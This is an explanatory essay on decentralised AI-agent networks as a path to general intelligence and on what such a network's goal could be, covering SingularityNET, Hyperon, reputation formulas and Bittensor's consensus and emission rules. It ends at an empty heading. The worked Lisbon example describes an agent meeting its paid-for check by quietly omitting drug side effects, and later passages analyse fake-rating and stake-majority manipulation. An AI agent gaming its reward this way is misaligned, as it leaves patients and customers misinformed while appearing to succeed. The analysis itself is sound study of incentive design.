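# Decentralised networks of AI agents as a route to general intelligence, and the problem of their goals

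## What a decentralised network of AI agents is, and what it could mean for one to have a goal

A decentralised network of AI agents is a collection of AI programs, belonging to different people and companies, that exchange tasks, information and money with no single party in charge. Computer scientists have built small networks of cooperating programs for decades. A more ambitious idea is that such a network could amount to an artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a general-purpose AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Some people are deliberately working towards this, including the founders of SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think it might also happen without anyone planning it. They call the result "patchwork AGI",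 meaning that the network as a whole has a general ability that no single member has.

With a single AI model, one can at least ask what its developer trained it to do, but a network has many developers, who may have wanted different things. What the network as a whole would pursue, if anything, depends a good deal on what "decentralised" and "the network's goal" mean, and people use both terms in several ways.

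### Agents and the ties between them

An agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective. Today it is usually a language model plus software that gives the model a memory and lets it use tools, such as a search engine or a program for running code. The objective normally comes from the agent's owner or user, and it can be as modest as translating a document by noon.

A network is heterogeneous when its members differ in model, skills, owner or objective. Tomašev and colleagues expect heterogeneity because the best model available costs too much for most tasks, so businesses settle for cheaper ones that are good enough. They add that the software developers wrap around a model to improve it in one field can make it worse in others, which pushes agents further towards specialisation. They give the example of a financial report that no single agent in the network could have produced.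 One agent searches for market news and company filings, another extracts the revenue figures, another runs code to find trends, and a coordinating agent assembles the result.

The members of such a network are also loosely coupled, which *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) defines as spending most of their time computing and little of it communicating. *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving* (Durfee, Lesser and Corkill) describes networks of this kind as groups of problem solvers that can each work independently but face problems none of them can finish alone. In a single neural network, by contrast, each layer needs the previous layer's output before it can do anything. A loosely coupled agent can pursue its own objective between messages, and the other agents see only what it sends them.

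### Three senses of "decentralised"

A network can be decentralised in ownership, meaning that many parties own its members; in control, meaning that no single party directs or can overrule the whole network; or in computation, meaning only that the work runs on many machines.

A company that runs thousands of copies of one model has decentralised only the computation. The copies may bargain, vote and disagree with one another, but the company can still retrain or switch off all of them at any time. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* makes the same point about Internet services. Spreading a service over many machines protects it from a cut cable or a failed server, but it doesn't stop one firm from controlling the service or extracting rent from it. Large cloud providers have redundant equipment in many places, but each generally relies on a single codebase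 and a single management system.

Decentralised control can also exist without decentralised ownership. In Smith's contract net, any node (a processor in the network) with a task to hand out announces it, other nodes bid, and the announcing node awards a contract to the bidder it ranks best. No node directs the rest or stores all the data. But a single laboratory could own all the nodes and step in whenever it liked.

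| Arrangement | Many owners | No central controller | Many machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company's thousands of copies of one model | no | no | yes |
| A contract net inside one laboratory | no | only while the laboratory leaves it alone | yes |
| Independent agents on a platform that can expel them | yes | no | yes |
| Independent agents trading under rules that no one party can change | yes | yes | yes |

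The bottom row describes what enthusiasts usually have in mind, which is difficult to achieve and maintain. Nottingham observes that efforts to decentralise a function often just move the centre elsewhere, such as into its governance or the software everyone runs. He gives the example of blockchain currencies, many of which show considerable concentration in voting or mining power, in who holds the funds, and in the code.

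### Paying strangers

Agents with different owners need a way to pay one another. One option is a blockchain, a list of records that many computers keep in common. Each new batch of records contains a short digital fingerprint of the batch before it, so altering an old entry would break the later fingerprints, and the other computers would notice. A token is a unit of value recorded on this list. Owners can use tokens to pay for work and, in some projects, to vote. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that moves tokens when some condition holds. It can hold a client's payment until a job is done, or hold a deposit (a stake) that a worker forfeits for bad behaviour. It can't tell whether a translation is any good. Tomašev and colleagues point out that someone or something outside has to judge that. For complicated tasks they expect the judge to be another AI, which then needs its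 own protection against manipulation.

### One request, four owners

Suppose a charity for kidney patients in Lisbon wants a two-page summary in Portuguese of last year's trials of a new drug, with every figure checked against the original papers. The charity puts 20 tokens into a smart contract on a network whose founders say on their website that they built it to bring medical knowledge to everyone.

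Agent A, which belongs to a small software firm, takes the request and announces the task. Agent B, which belongs to a university spin-off, wins the bidding. It finds eleven papers and writes a summary in English, then hires agent C, which belongs to a translation agency in Porto, to translate it into Portuguese. Agent D belongs to an auditing company. It compares each figure in the finished summary with the papers and returns a pass or a fail. If the summary passes, the contract pays A, B and D, and B pays C out of its share. If it fails, the charity gets its money back, minus D's fee.

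A delegates to B, and B delegates to C. In Smith's terms, a manager monitors a task and deals with the result, while a contractor carries the task out. B is therefore A's contractor and C's manager at the same time. A is at the top of this job but not of the network, because A may work for C on a later job.

In the contract net, the manager monitors the work itself, which is fine when all the nodes cooperate on one problem. Here, A earns nothing unless the summary passes, so it has a reason to approve bad work, which is why the founders made D the judge instead. The charity pays for everything but cannot read eleven papers, so it has to rely on D's verdict. If every job on the network has to go through D, one auditing company decides what counts as good work for everybody. Ownership of such a network is decentralised, but it is much less clear that control is.

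### Four things "the network's goal" can mean

This network's stated purpose is the one its founders give on their website. It may explain why the network exists, but changing that wording would not by itself change any of the summaries.

The members' own goals are different. A's owner wants a profit on each job, and B's owner wants as many jobs as possible. C's owner is collecting pairs of medical sentences to train its next translation model, and D's owner wants a reputation for verdicts that nobody disputes. Each owner has instructed its agent to serve that aim. The owners don't object to bringing medical knowledge to everyone, but none of their agents is pursuing it.

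The rewarded goal is whatever the payment rule pays for. This rule pays for a pass from D, which checks the figures in a summary but doesn't look for missing ones. Suppose the papers report side effects only in long supplementary tables. A summary that omits the side effects will pass as easily as one that includes them, and B can produce it with less work. B can then meet the rewarded goal without lying or breaking a rule, but it doesn't serve the stated purpose, because the charity's patients get two accurate pages that leave out something they needed to know.

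The remaining candidate is the collective goal, the objective that best predicts what the network as a whole does. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) take this approach in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent when one can predict its joint behaviour by treating that behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal. They do not require a leader, shared intentions or a common objective among the members.

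Their simplest example is the actor–critic method of machine learning, in which an "actor" chooses an action *a* and a "critic" supplies a function *q* that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to maximise the prediction *q(a)*, and the critic tries to minimise the gap between *q(a)* and the true reward *r*. Neither has the goal of maximising *r*, but together they behave like a single agent that does. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, a model with one agent maximising *r* is a faithful simplification of the model with two.

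In a network with payments, agents that each try to earn as much as they can won't necessarily maximise the total payout, so the rewarded goal doesn't settle what the network as a whole is maximising. Suppose that another hundred charities a month ask for summaries of papers that sit behind a paywall. A subscription would cost B's owner 300 tokens a month. Each of the four owners clears 2 tokens on a job that passes, so the extra jobs would bring them 800 tokens in total, a gain of 500 after paying for the subscription. But B's owner would collect only 200 of the 800 and would pay the whole 300. Unless somebody arranges for the four to share the cost, B's owner won't subscribe, and the network will turn away those hundred charities every month.

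Assuming that this network's objective is to "summarise whatever is free to read, as cheaply as D will allow" predicts its behaviour much better than assuming that it maximises total payout, which gives the wrong prediction. The founders never stated the objective of summarising free papers, no owner gave it to an agent, and the payment rule doesn't mention free papers.

One problem with defining goals by prediction is that some goals fit any behaviour. Economists and computer scientists usually write a goal as a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. If a utility function gives every outcome the same number, any behaviour is optimal under it, so it never makes a false prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues note that it never makes an informative one either. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour changes under at least some change in the workings of the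 system around it.

This suggests some experiments for the Lisbon network. If the journals drop their paywalls, the network should start serving the hundred charities. If D begins to check for missing side effects, they should appear in the summaries. If the founders merely rewrite their website, nothing should happen. If a proposed collective goal correctly predicts such results, that is some evidence for it. But there may be no single objective that predicts the network well, only the four agents' separate goals. In that case the network has no collective goal, even if its stated purpose is clear.

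Tomašev and colleagues allow that AI agents might form group agents, as people do in corporations. A group agent acts as a coherent body and can have motives that its members lack. They also allow that AI agents might just trade, as people do in financial markets, coordinated by prices.

### Minsky's society and Miller and Drexler's market

Both possibilities have precedents from the 1980s. Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) described a mind as a large society of simple processes, which he called agents. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory to discussions between Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT in the early 1970s. They and their students had built a robot that looked at a structure of children's blocks and built a copy. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, such as Move, See and Grasp, and no single method of seeing worked well by itself.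 Minsky came to think that intelligence in general works this way. He used the word "agency" for a society of agents that does something none of them could do alone, and observed that an agency looks like a single agent to anyone who ignores its inner workings.

Minsky's agents were far simpler than today's, each on the scale of a subroutine. Singh warns against taking the word "society" too literally, because people are generalists and these agents were not. The agents in a society of mind also all belonged to a single mind, so the computation was spread over many parts that did not have different owners.

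Miller and Drexler (1988) introduced separate owners in *Markets and Computation*. They proposed agoric systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs written by different people would trade services. The owners of storage space and processor time would charge for their use, each program would pass its costs on to the programs it served, perhaps with a royalty for its author, and the final user would pay the bill. A companion paper, Drexler and Miller (1988), *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, recast the scheduling of processor time as an auction. Because haggling over small enough transactions costs more than it saves, they predicted that some parts of the system would be centrally directed, much like firms in an economy. Their proposal also included a version of agent D, a new program with no reputation. It could post a cash bond to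 guarantee its work, provided that both sides trusted some third party to hold the bond and judge the result.

Miller and Drexler wrote that the programs in such a market would have diverse goals, but "the system as a whole will typically have no goals". They thought the system could still be highly intelligent. Someone sitting an intelligence test works towards goals that the examiner sets, and in their view one can judge a society or a market in the same way, by the range of goals it can achieve for the individuals who use it and by how quickly and efficiently it achieves them.

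This picture is attractive because a network with no goal of its own would serve its customers very capably. In the Lisbon case, it fits the charity that asked for a summary and got one. It fits less well with the missing side effects and the hundred charities that the network turned away, because no customer asked for either. Jørgensen and colleagues list a market of buyers and sellers among the groups that people might reasonably view as a collective agent. Under their definition, one would have to look at how a particular market behaves when its circumstances change to tell whether it has a goal, because being a market doesn't settle the question.

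## SingularityNET and the plan to let general intelligence emerge from a market of agents

Miller and Drexler expected their market of programs to serve its customers without having goals of its own. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who has been trying to build general AI since the 1990s, wants a similar market and expects it to become a mind. He and four co-authors set out the plan in a 2017 white paper for SingularityNET, the AI marketplace he still leads.

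In a video for the website Big Think, Goertzel said he wanted developers to be able to offer AI services without going through a big technology company, and he also wanted to work towards an AGI that benefits people. He realised that one platform could serve both aims. On his platform, programs by different authors would compete for customers, but also share data and send one another requests for help. He calls the result "a society and economy of minds", and thinks it would itself be a kind of mind.

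The idea is older than blockchains. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), by Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, describes Goertzel's attempt in the late 1990s to run large numbers of self-organising agents across the internet, in a project called Webmind. The technology of the time wasn't good enough, and he moved on to designs with a more fixed structure.

### How an agent would find work

The owner of agent C, the translator from Porto, starts by publishing it on the platform, which adds it to a record of members and their services. Goertzel says that without a blockchain, some central party would have to keep that record, decide who may join and make every change to the rules. He thinks that if many computers hold copies of the record, the participants can run the network democratically instead.

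Next, C's owner has to describe what C does in a form other programs can read. Goertzel and his colleague Nil Geisweiller proposed a language for this, AI-DSL, in 2020. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, describes it as "dependently typed". A type is a label for the kind of data a program accepts or returns, and a dependent type can refer to the data itself. C's description could therefore specify that C returns exactly as many Portuguese sentences as it receives English ones. Before anyone pays, software could then check that C can use B's output.

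In the Hyperon paper, Jan Horlings, SingularityNET's chief product officer, says that AI-DSL would also act as a matchmaker, comparing services by speed, price, quality and reputation and combining several to meet a request. The charity could type its request in ordinary language without ever learning that four agents had handled it. C's owner would receive AGIX, SingularityNET's token, for each successful call. This was still a plan in 2023, when the company was developing AI-DSL. A matchmaker that handled every request would also become a new centre of the network, much like auditor D in Lisbon, although Horlings says that customers could still go to a service directly.

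C might return the right number of sentences but get half of them wrong. The type check would not catch this, so the network also needs a record of how well C has done its earlier jobs.

### The reputation formula

Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2018), in *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies*, proposed a system in which a rating counts for more if the customer paid more and has a good reputation. In its simplest form, agent *i*'s score for a period is

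*dF*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*F*ᵢⱼ × *G*ᵢⱼ × *R*ⱼ) / Σⱼ (*G*ᵢⱼ × *R*ⱼ)

where *F*ᵢⱼ is the rating that customer *j* gives, *G*ᵢⱼ is the amount *j* paid, and *R*ⱼ is *j*'s own reputation at the end of the previous period.

Suppose B, the agent that writes summaries, has two customers. A hospital with a reputation of 0.8 pays 50 tokens and gives a rating of 0.6. A charity with a reputation of 0.5 pays 20 tokens and gives a rating of 1. The hospital's rating has a weight of 40 and the charity's a weight of 10, so B scores 34/50, or 0.68. Now suppose B's owner invents ten customers, each with a reputation of 0.1, who each pay 2 tokens and give a rating of 1. The weighted score rises only to 0.69, whereas a plain average of the ratings would rise from 0.80 to 0.97.

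The system then divides each agent's score by the highest score in that period and averages the result with the agent's old reputation, weighting each by the length of time it covers. If the best agent scored 0.92 this week, B's 0.69 becomes 0.75. If B had already been on the network for nine weeks and had a reputation of 0.5, its new reputation is (9 × 0.5 + 0.75)/10, or 0.525, so one week's high score changes its reputation only slightly, even if it was earned dishonestly.

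But an agent can exploit this formula if *all* of its customers are fake. If they all give it a rating of 1, the weights cancel out and it gets a perfect score of 1, no matter how little they pay. In *A Reputation System for Marketplaces*, Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019) simulated a version without the denominator, in which tiny payments earn a tiny score. However, an excellent agent with few customers also scores low in this version.

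Their largest simulated market had 1,000 agents trading for six months. One agent in five was a scammer, and each scammer made ten times as many transactions as an honest agent. Fake buyers gave fake sellers top ratings. Honest buyers chose at random among sellers whose reputation was above a threshold, and never went back to one that had cheated them. The table gives the share of honest buyers' spending that went to scammers.

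| Average honest purchase, compared with a scammer's | No reputation system | Ratings not weighted by payment | Ratings weighted by payment | Payments alone, no ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times as large | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 20 times as large | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 100 times as large | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Ratings that ignored payment were useless in every condition Kolonin and colleagues tried. Weighting ratings by payment helped a lot when fake purchases were very small, but much less when they were larger. They say it may be safer to use no reputation system in markets where the volume of scammers' trade approaches that of honest trade.

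They also found that the scores could warn buyers about a scammer only after the scammer had cheated someone. When buyers used the scores to avoid scammers, the scammers collected fewer bad ratings, and the scores became less accurate. Except in the healthiest markets, settings that caught more scammers also misjudged more honest sellers.

SingularityNET researchers were testing their own system against crude simulated scammers, which sold nothing of value and never changed tactics. B is a harder case, because the charity can't tell that B's summary leaves out the side effects and will probably give it full marks.

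### Where the general intelligence would come from

A market can help customers find honest specialists without being generally intelligent. Another early proposal also leaves out how a market would become generally intelligent. In *Multi-agent systems and decentralized artificial superintelligence*, Ponomarev and Voronkov (2017) designed SONM, a market for spare computing power. People with idle machines would work for "hubs", which would hand out tasks using BOINC, an existing program for volunteer computing. An Ethereum smart contract would hold the customer's money until the customer approved the result. Before joining a hub, a machine owner's agent would check that the hub had funds and ask other owners' agents about it.

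Ponomarev and Voronkov thought this market could learn which programs run best on which machines, and then grow into a general intelligence made of many single-purpose AIs. A customer could ask for a currency forecast or a drawing of a three-storey Japanese house. They claimed the system could solve any problem, "with the appropriate application on the hubs, of course". Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty, because the market can find a program that already exists, but more computing power won't supply one that nobody has written.

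Goertzel proposes that the missing ability would come partly from the reputation system, which Kolonin and colleagues thought could do more than catch cheats. Any learning system needs a way to work out which of its parts deserve credit for a success, and reputation could do that in a network of agents. Assigning credit well takes intelligence, so they expected better reputations and a more intelligent network to develop together.

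The rest of the proposal is Hyperon, an open-source design for a general AI. Its core is the Atomspace, which stores knowledge and programs in one large web of linked items. Programs in Hyperon's own language, MeTTa, are stored there and can rewrite one another. Logical reasoning, program learning and several other methods work on the same store. Goertzel hopes this will lead to what he calls cognitive synergy, meaning that when one method gets stuck, another can use its partial results to help it. Language models can be added as "neural lobes" that the other parts query.

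Goertzel and colleagues plan to spread the Atomspace over machines with many owners. Each piece would be a SingularityNET agent. A protocol called NuNet would manage the computer it runs on, and another called Hypercycle would carry its messages securely to the other pieces. By late 2023 they had tested a distributed Atomspace holding 300 million items on a cluster of five servers, which presumably all had the same owner.

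Goertzel believes that a mind is a set of patterns in a system. On this view, a mind's parts can be in many places and have many owners, as long as they respond to one another in the right way, so he thinks the whole network could have a mind.

There is some tension, though, between a market and cognitive synergy, which needs agents to share their intermediate results. Agents' inner workings are usually kept private in a market, and C's owner has good commercial reasons not to show B how C translates. Pieces of Hyperon could share intermediate results because one team designed them to fit together, but this is much harder to arrange among programs written by strangers.

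It is also unclear how much the market would contribute. Horlings describes Hyperon as a very general service among many narrower ones, which would serve it as plug-ins. Goertzel and colleagues say that Hyperon could run well on ordinary server farms without any of the decentralised tools, although it would then be difficult to join up parts with different owners. If Hyperon worked, the result might be an AGI with many owners but not really a patchwork AGI, because most of the network's general ability could come from a single design, while the other members supplied machines, data and specialist skills.

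### What exists so far

In 2024 SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance with two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, and they agreed to merge their tokens into one. Ocean Protocol announced its withdrawal in October 2025.

Goertzel is also chief executive of the Alliance, which is developing ASI:Chain, a blockchain for AI agents. He discusses it in an undated DL Research interview, *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*. ASI:Chain then had a DevNet, a trial version for developers, but had not yet launched its Testnet for wider trials or its Mainnet for live use.

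In the interview, which consists of the company's own claims, Goertzel says that ASI:Chain will divide its work among "shards" that run in parallel, and that each shard can use its own method for agreeing on the record. Smart contracts written in MeTTa would reason, exploring several alternatives before committing to one. He expects the first demand to come from work that needs a lot of computing or coordination, such as markets for computing power. Goertzel doesn't say how many independently owned agents are on the network or how often they pay one another, which would be more informative.

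### Goals that come and go

Goertzel doesn't want to give an AGI one fixed goal. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *AGI 22 Opening Message*, he opened the AGI-22 conference in August 2022 with a keynote, "Open-ended Motivations for AGI". The Hyperon paper explains the idea, which owes a lot to David Weinbaum, who wrote his doctoral thesis on "open-ended intelligence".

In a book he dates to 1991, Goertzel defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Weinbaum's work later led Goertzel to see goals as secondary. Weinbaum describes an intelligent system as one that maintains itself as a distinct thing while trying to become more than it is. In his account, goals form during this process, guide the system for a time, and then dissolve. Goertzel says his own life has gone much like this.

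If a network behaved this way, its collective goal might be real but temporary, so an objective that predicted its behaviour very well in January could fail to predict it in June.

Goertzel has sketched a design called GOLEM that could limit how fast a system's goals change. One program acts in the world while another searches for a better program to replace it. A predictor estimates what each candidate would bring about, a goal evaluator scores those outcomes, and the best candidate takes over. In a "fixed" GOLEM, the goal evaluator never changes. Goertzel wrote in 2021 that this version seems easier to prove safe, but he finds it peculiar to bind an advanced system for ever to requirements written by much less advanced ones. In an "adaptive" GOLEM, everything can change. The 2023 paper suggests letting the top-level goals change, but usually much more slowly than the rest, and says that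 nobody understands well how such a system's goals would evolve. GOLEM also has a single goal evaluator, and it isn't obvious who would write or run one for a network with nobody in charge.

Some theorists expect self-modifying systems to end up with pathological goals, such as megalomania or endlessly stimulating their own reward signal. Goertzel sees no rational reason to believe this. He suspects that if such systems tend towards anything, it is more likely to be compassion, though he said clearly in 2023 that this was an intuition.

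Goertzel was still unsure in May 2026, when he debated Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates. In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel says that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it started out nasty, but that he has tried to convince himself of this and hasn't "quite managed to yet". Shapira took this as partial agreement with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Goertzel disagreed and called the thesis dishonest and misleading.

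Goertzel's position can be made consistent, because something can be possible in principle and still be a poor guide to the AIs that people will actually build. But if he isn't convinced that a nasty superintelligence would become kind, he has to allow that it might stay nasty. How an AGI starts out and who brings it up then matter a great deal, and his answer is the democratic network.

### From a democratic network to an ethical one

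Goertzel thinks the best-funded AI teams work mostly on "selling, killing, spying and gambling". He fears that an AGI that grew out of such work would pursue its owner's goals without question and never develop the self-reflection that mature ethics requires. He writes that SingularityNET rests on the hypothesis that a democratic, decentralised basis is more likely to produce flexible and reflective systems, in which advanced ethics can emerge. He does not argue for this hypothesis in the 2021 paper, but refers readers to SingularityNET's white papers.

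The fear is reasonable, because an AGI that can't question its owner's goal can't improve on it either. But an AGI that can question its goals may change them for the worse, so this flexibility allows good values without making them likely. Goertzel also argues that good outcomes are less likely if a small group controls the first powerful AGIs. He may be right, but the danger of what a small group would do isn't evidence of what values a network would develop.

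The network's customers may matter more than its constitution. Goertzel thinks that early AGIs will pick up attitudes from the work they do, and that healthcare and education would push them towards compassion. In an open market, that work is whatever people will pay for. He expects ASI:Chain's applications to include robots that find their way around hospitals, but also "financial engines that adapt to different market regimes". If by "gambling" he means financial trading, as he presumably does, the network would take on some of the work that he blames for corrupting other AIs. The reputation system wouldn't correct this, because it measures whether paying customers are satisfied, and the patients in Lisbon who needed to know about the side effects can't rate anyone.

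Goertzel's more direct suggestion is to give Hyperon a lobe containing a language model trained to imitate human moral judgement, and to have it assess each action in advance. A single company could install this in all its agents, but in a network without central control each owner would decide whether to install it, and agents without the lobe might well be faster and cheaper to run. The members could vote to make it compulsory, but they would need a way to check that everyone complied.

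It is also doubtful that the voting would be very democratic. Goertzel cites delegated proof-of-stake as an example of a democratic mechanism on ASI:Chain. Under this mechanism, token holders appoint delegates to run the blockchain, and larger stakes carry more weight. In 2018, he and Kolonin criticised the same mechanism, writing that it "just makes the distributed system manually controlled". Znidar and Kolonin (2026), also writing for SingularityNET, criticise token voting in *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation* for concentrating influence in large holders, who may have little to do with the network's day-to-day activity.

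Znidar and Kolonin would rather base influence on reputation, including reputation earned elsewhere. In one of their examples, 80% of an agent's score comes from its record on the network and 20% from an outside source. If an agent with the default score of 0.5 on both then passes an identity check, its outside score rises to 1 and its combined score rises from 0.5 to 0.6. They say simulations are still needed to test, among other things, how well the system resists manipulation.

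This might give people who do useful work more influence than people who merely hold tokens. But money would still matter, because the formula gives more weight to ratings from customers who pay more. The 2019 simulation suggests this weighting is hard to avoid, since ratings that ignored payment did nothing to stop fraud. If a network used the same scores for voting, its biggest spenders would therefore have the most influence over how much each person's vote counts.

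## Bittensor and the goal set by a scoring rule

Znidar and Kolonin wanted to stop large token holders from dominating SingularityNET's votes. Bittensor, a rival network that Jacob Steeves and Ala Shaabana founded in 2019, deliberately gives large token holders more votes. It has no counterpart to Hyperon, and its designers offer no theory of how a network might acquire good values. Bittensor creates new tokens and pays them to programs whose work receives high scores from members called validators.

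Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* describes the project's mission as providing an alternative to frontier models from a handful of corporations. But the payment rule doesn't include this mission or specify which work is worth doing. Bittensor is therefore a fairly pure case of a network with little to guide it beyond the goal it rewards.

### Miners, validators and subnets

Bittensor consists of 128 subnets, each for one kind of work, such as generating text or predicting prices. A subnet's owner decides what the work is and how validators should test it. Miners do the work, usually by running an AI model, and validators send them tasks and score the answers. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, which includes tokens that other people have entrusted to it in return for a share of its earnings.

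Suppose the owner of agent C, the translator from Porto, registers it as a miner on a subnet for medical translation. C would need customers on SingularityNET, but here it needs only validators, because its pay comes from newly created tokens, known as emission. It could earn an income even if no hospital ever used its translations. Existing token holders bear the cost, since each of their tokens becomes a smaller share of the total.

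The main token is TAO. The blockchain creates 0.5 TAO every 12 seconds, or about 3,600 a day. Maymin (2026) valued this daily amount at roughly $1.2 million in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*. Each subnet also has its own token, called alpha, which people buy and sell for TAO in an automated pool. The blockchain adds the new TAO to these pools or uses it to buy alpha from them, and the subnet pays its members in new alpha. The standard split is 18% for the owner, 41% for the miners, and 41% for the validators and their backers, according to Bittensor's *Emissions*. Owners have been able to change this split since October 2026, but miners must get at least 33%, according to Bittensor's *Releases*.

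### Which subnets get the new TAO

The chain first works out each subnet's share of demand:

*s*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(1 − *b*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ(1 − *b*ⱼ)

Here *p*ᵢ is a moving average of the price of subnet *i*'s alpha, and *b*ᵢ is the fraction of miners' pay that the subnet withheld by assigning it to its owner's accounts. A subnet that withholds all of its miners' pay gets no TAO.

Since 27 July 2026, the chain has also multiplied each share by a "gate", *s*ᵢ³ / (*s*ᵢ³ + θ³), and then scaled the results so that they add up to 1. To find θ, it ranks the subnets by demand and adds up their shares from the top until the total reaches 61%. The share of the last subnet added is θ. If θ is 1%, a subnet with 2% of demand keeps 8/9 of its share before scaling, and one with 0.5% keeps 1/9. The first subnet therefore gets 32 times as much TAO as the second, with four times as much demand.

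Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) presents the gate as a way to stop paying idle subnets. It estimates that the top eight subnets' share would rise from 32.8% to 52.7%, and puts θ at about the 32nd-ranked subnet. *The emission gate (spec 440)*, by Taostats, a site that tracks the blockchain, puts θ at the 18th, probably because it accounts for withheld pay. On the day the gate opened, 35 of the 128 subnets were withholding all their miners' pay.

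### The Yuma consensus algorithm

Within each subnet, an algorithm called Yuma consensus turns validators' scores into pay, by default about every 72 minutes. Each validator scores the miners by dividing a total weight of 1 among them. Let *W*ᵢⱼ be the weight that validator *i* gives miner *j*, and let *S*ᵢ be validator *i*'s share of the stake. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the steps.

The chain finds the highest weight for miner *j* that enough stake supports:

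*W̄*ⱼ = the largest *w* for which Σᵢ *S*ᵢ[*W*ᵢⱼ ≥ *w*] ≥ κ

The bracket equals 1 if validator *i* gave at least *w* and 0 otherwise. The threshold κ is normally 0.5. The chain then cuts ("clips") any higher weight down to this level, adds up what remains, and pays each miner its share of the total:

*V*ᵢⱼ = min(*W*ᵢⱼ, *W̄*ⱼ)

*R*ⱼ = Σᵢ *S*ᵢ*V*ᵢⱼ

*I*ⱼ = *R*ⱼ / Σₖ *R*ₖ

Suppose the translation subnet has three validators, X, Y and Z, with 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 of the stake. They give miner C weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The only other miner, E, gets the remaining 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1.

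Only Z, with 20% of the stake, gave C 0.9. Y and Z, with 55% between them, both gave C at least 0.5, so 0.5 is the highest weight that a majority supports, and the chain clips Z's 0.9 to that. C's total is 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5, or 0.455. E's majority-supported weight is also 0.5, so the chain clips X's 0.6 to 0.5, and E's total is 0.42. C therefore earns 0.455/0.875, or 52%, of the miners' pay. In a young subnet that creates one alpha per block for its members, that is about 77 alpha every 72 minutes.

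Validators earn through "bonds" with the miners they support:

Δ*B*ᵢⱼ = *S*ᵢ*V*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *S*ₖ*V*ₖⱼ

In each round, the new bond is 10% of this value plus 90% of the old bond. Validator *i*'s share of the validators' pay is Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ*I*ⱼ. A subnet's owner can soften the penalty for clipped weights by replacing *V*ᵢⱼ in the bond formula with (1 − β)*W*ᵢⱼ + β*V*ᵢⱼ, but the default is the full penalty, β = 1. If the validators repeat the same weights every round, *R*ⱼ cancels out, and each validator's pay is proportional to its stake times the sum of its clipped weights.

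| Validator | Stake | Weights for C and E | After clipping | Share of validators' pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 45% | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 | 46.3% |
| Y | 35% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 40.0% |
| Z | 20% | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1 | 13.7% |

Clipping doesn't fully cancel Z's favouritism. If Z had given both miners 0.5, C would have earned 47.6% of the miners' pay. Z's actual scores raised this to 52% because the chain lowers high weights but never raises low ones, so Z's 0.1 for E counted in full. Z would have earned 20.9% of the validators' pay by scoring both miners equally. Favouring C therefore reduced Z's share by about 7 percentage points and raised C's by about 4. The two pools are the same size by default, so if C's owner were secretly running Z, the scheme would lose money.

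### What a majority of stake can do

A coalition with more than half the stake can take all of the miners' and validators' pay. Suppose that validators with 55% of the stake give all their weight to a miner they own, which returns gibberish, and that the honest validators, with the other 45%, give all of theirs to C. A majority of the stake supports a weight of 1 for the gibberish miner, and no majority supports any positive weight for C, so the chain clips every honest score to zero. The coalition then receives 82% of the alpha that the subnet distributes under the standard split, whereas it would have received nothing with 45% of the stake.

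The algorithm cannot detect that the 55% are the dishonest ones. Investors might notice, and if they sold the subnet's alpha, the token's price and the subnet's share of new TAO would fall.

Some coalitions can gain a majority of the stake from below half, because members can add their earnings to their stake. Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants, 64 of them validators, in which honest validators started with 60% of the stake. When validators on the same side agreed perfectly about the miners, honest miners had to supply 60% of the useful work for the honest side to keep its share. When the validators' weights varied by 40% of the average, honest miners had to supply 73%. Bittensor concludes that an attacker with 40% of the stake who does 30% of the useful work could eventually gain a majority. It reports that variation is typically between 20% and 40% in practice. The protection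 is therefore weakest when quality is hard to judge, although the algorithm is meant for that kind of work.

### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 6.7 million daily records from 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. They work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and collected 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

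These figures are a little less alarming than they seem, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, who don't vote. Among validators alone, the richest 1% still held about 66% of the stake in the median subnet, which is enough to control it.

Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile. In their data, this would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But a large holder could get around the cap by splitting its tokens among many wallets, and the calculation assumes that nobody would.

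Their data end the day before a major redesign, so they describe the old network. More recently, TAO Daily's *Yuma Weighs In on Root Reborn's Design* reported that one validator, a company also called Yuma, had passed 800,000 TAO of stake. Going by the totals in Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026), that is roughly a tenth of all staked TAO. Yuma's share of the voting power in a particular subnet could be quite different, because a subnet counts its own alpha in full and general TAO stake at only 18%.

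### Whether pay follows quality

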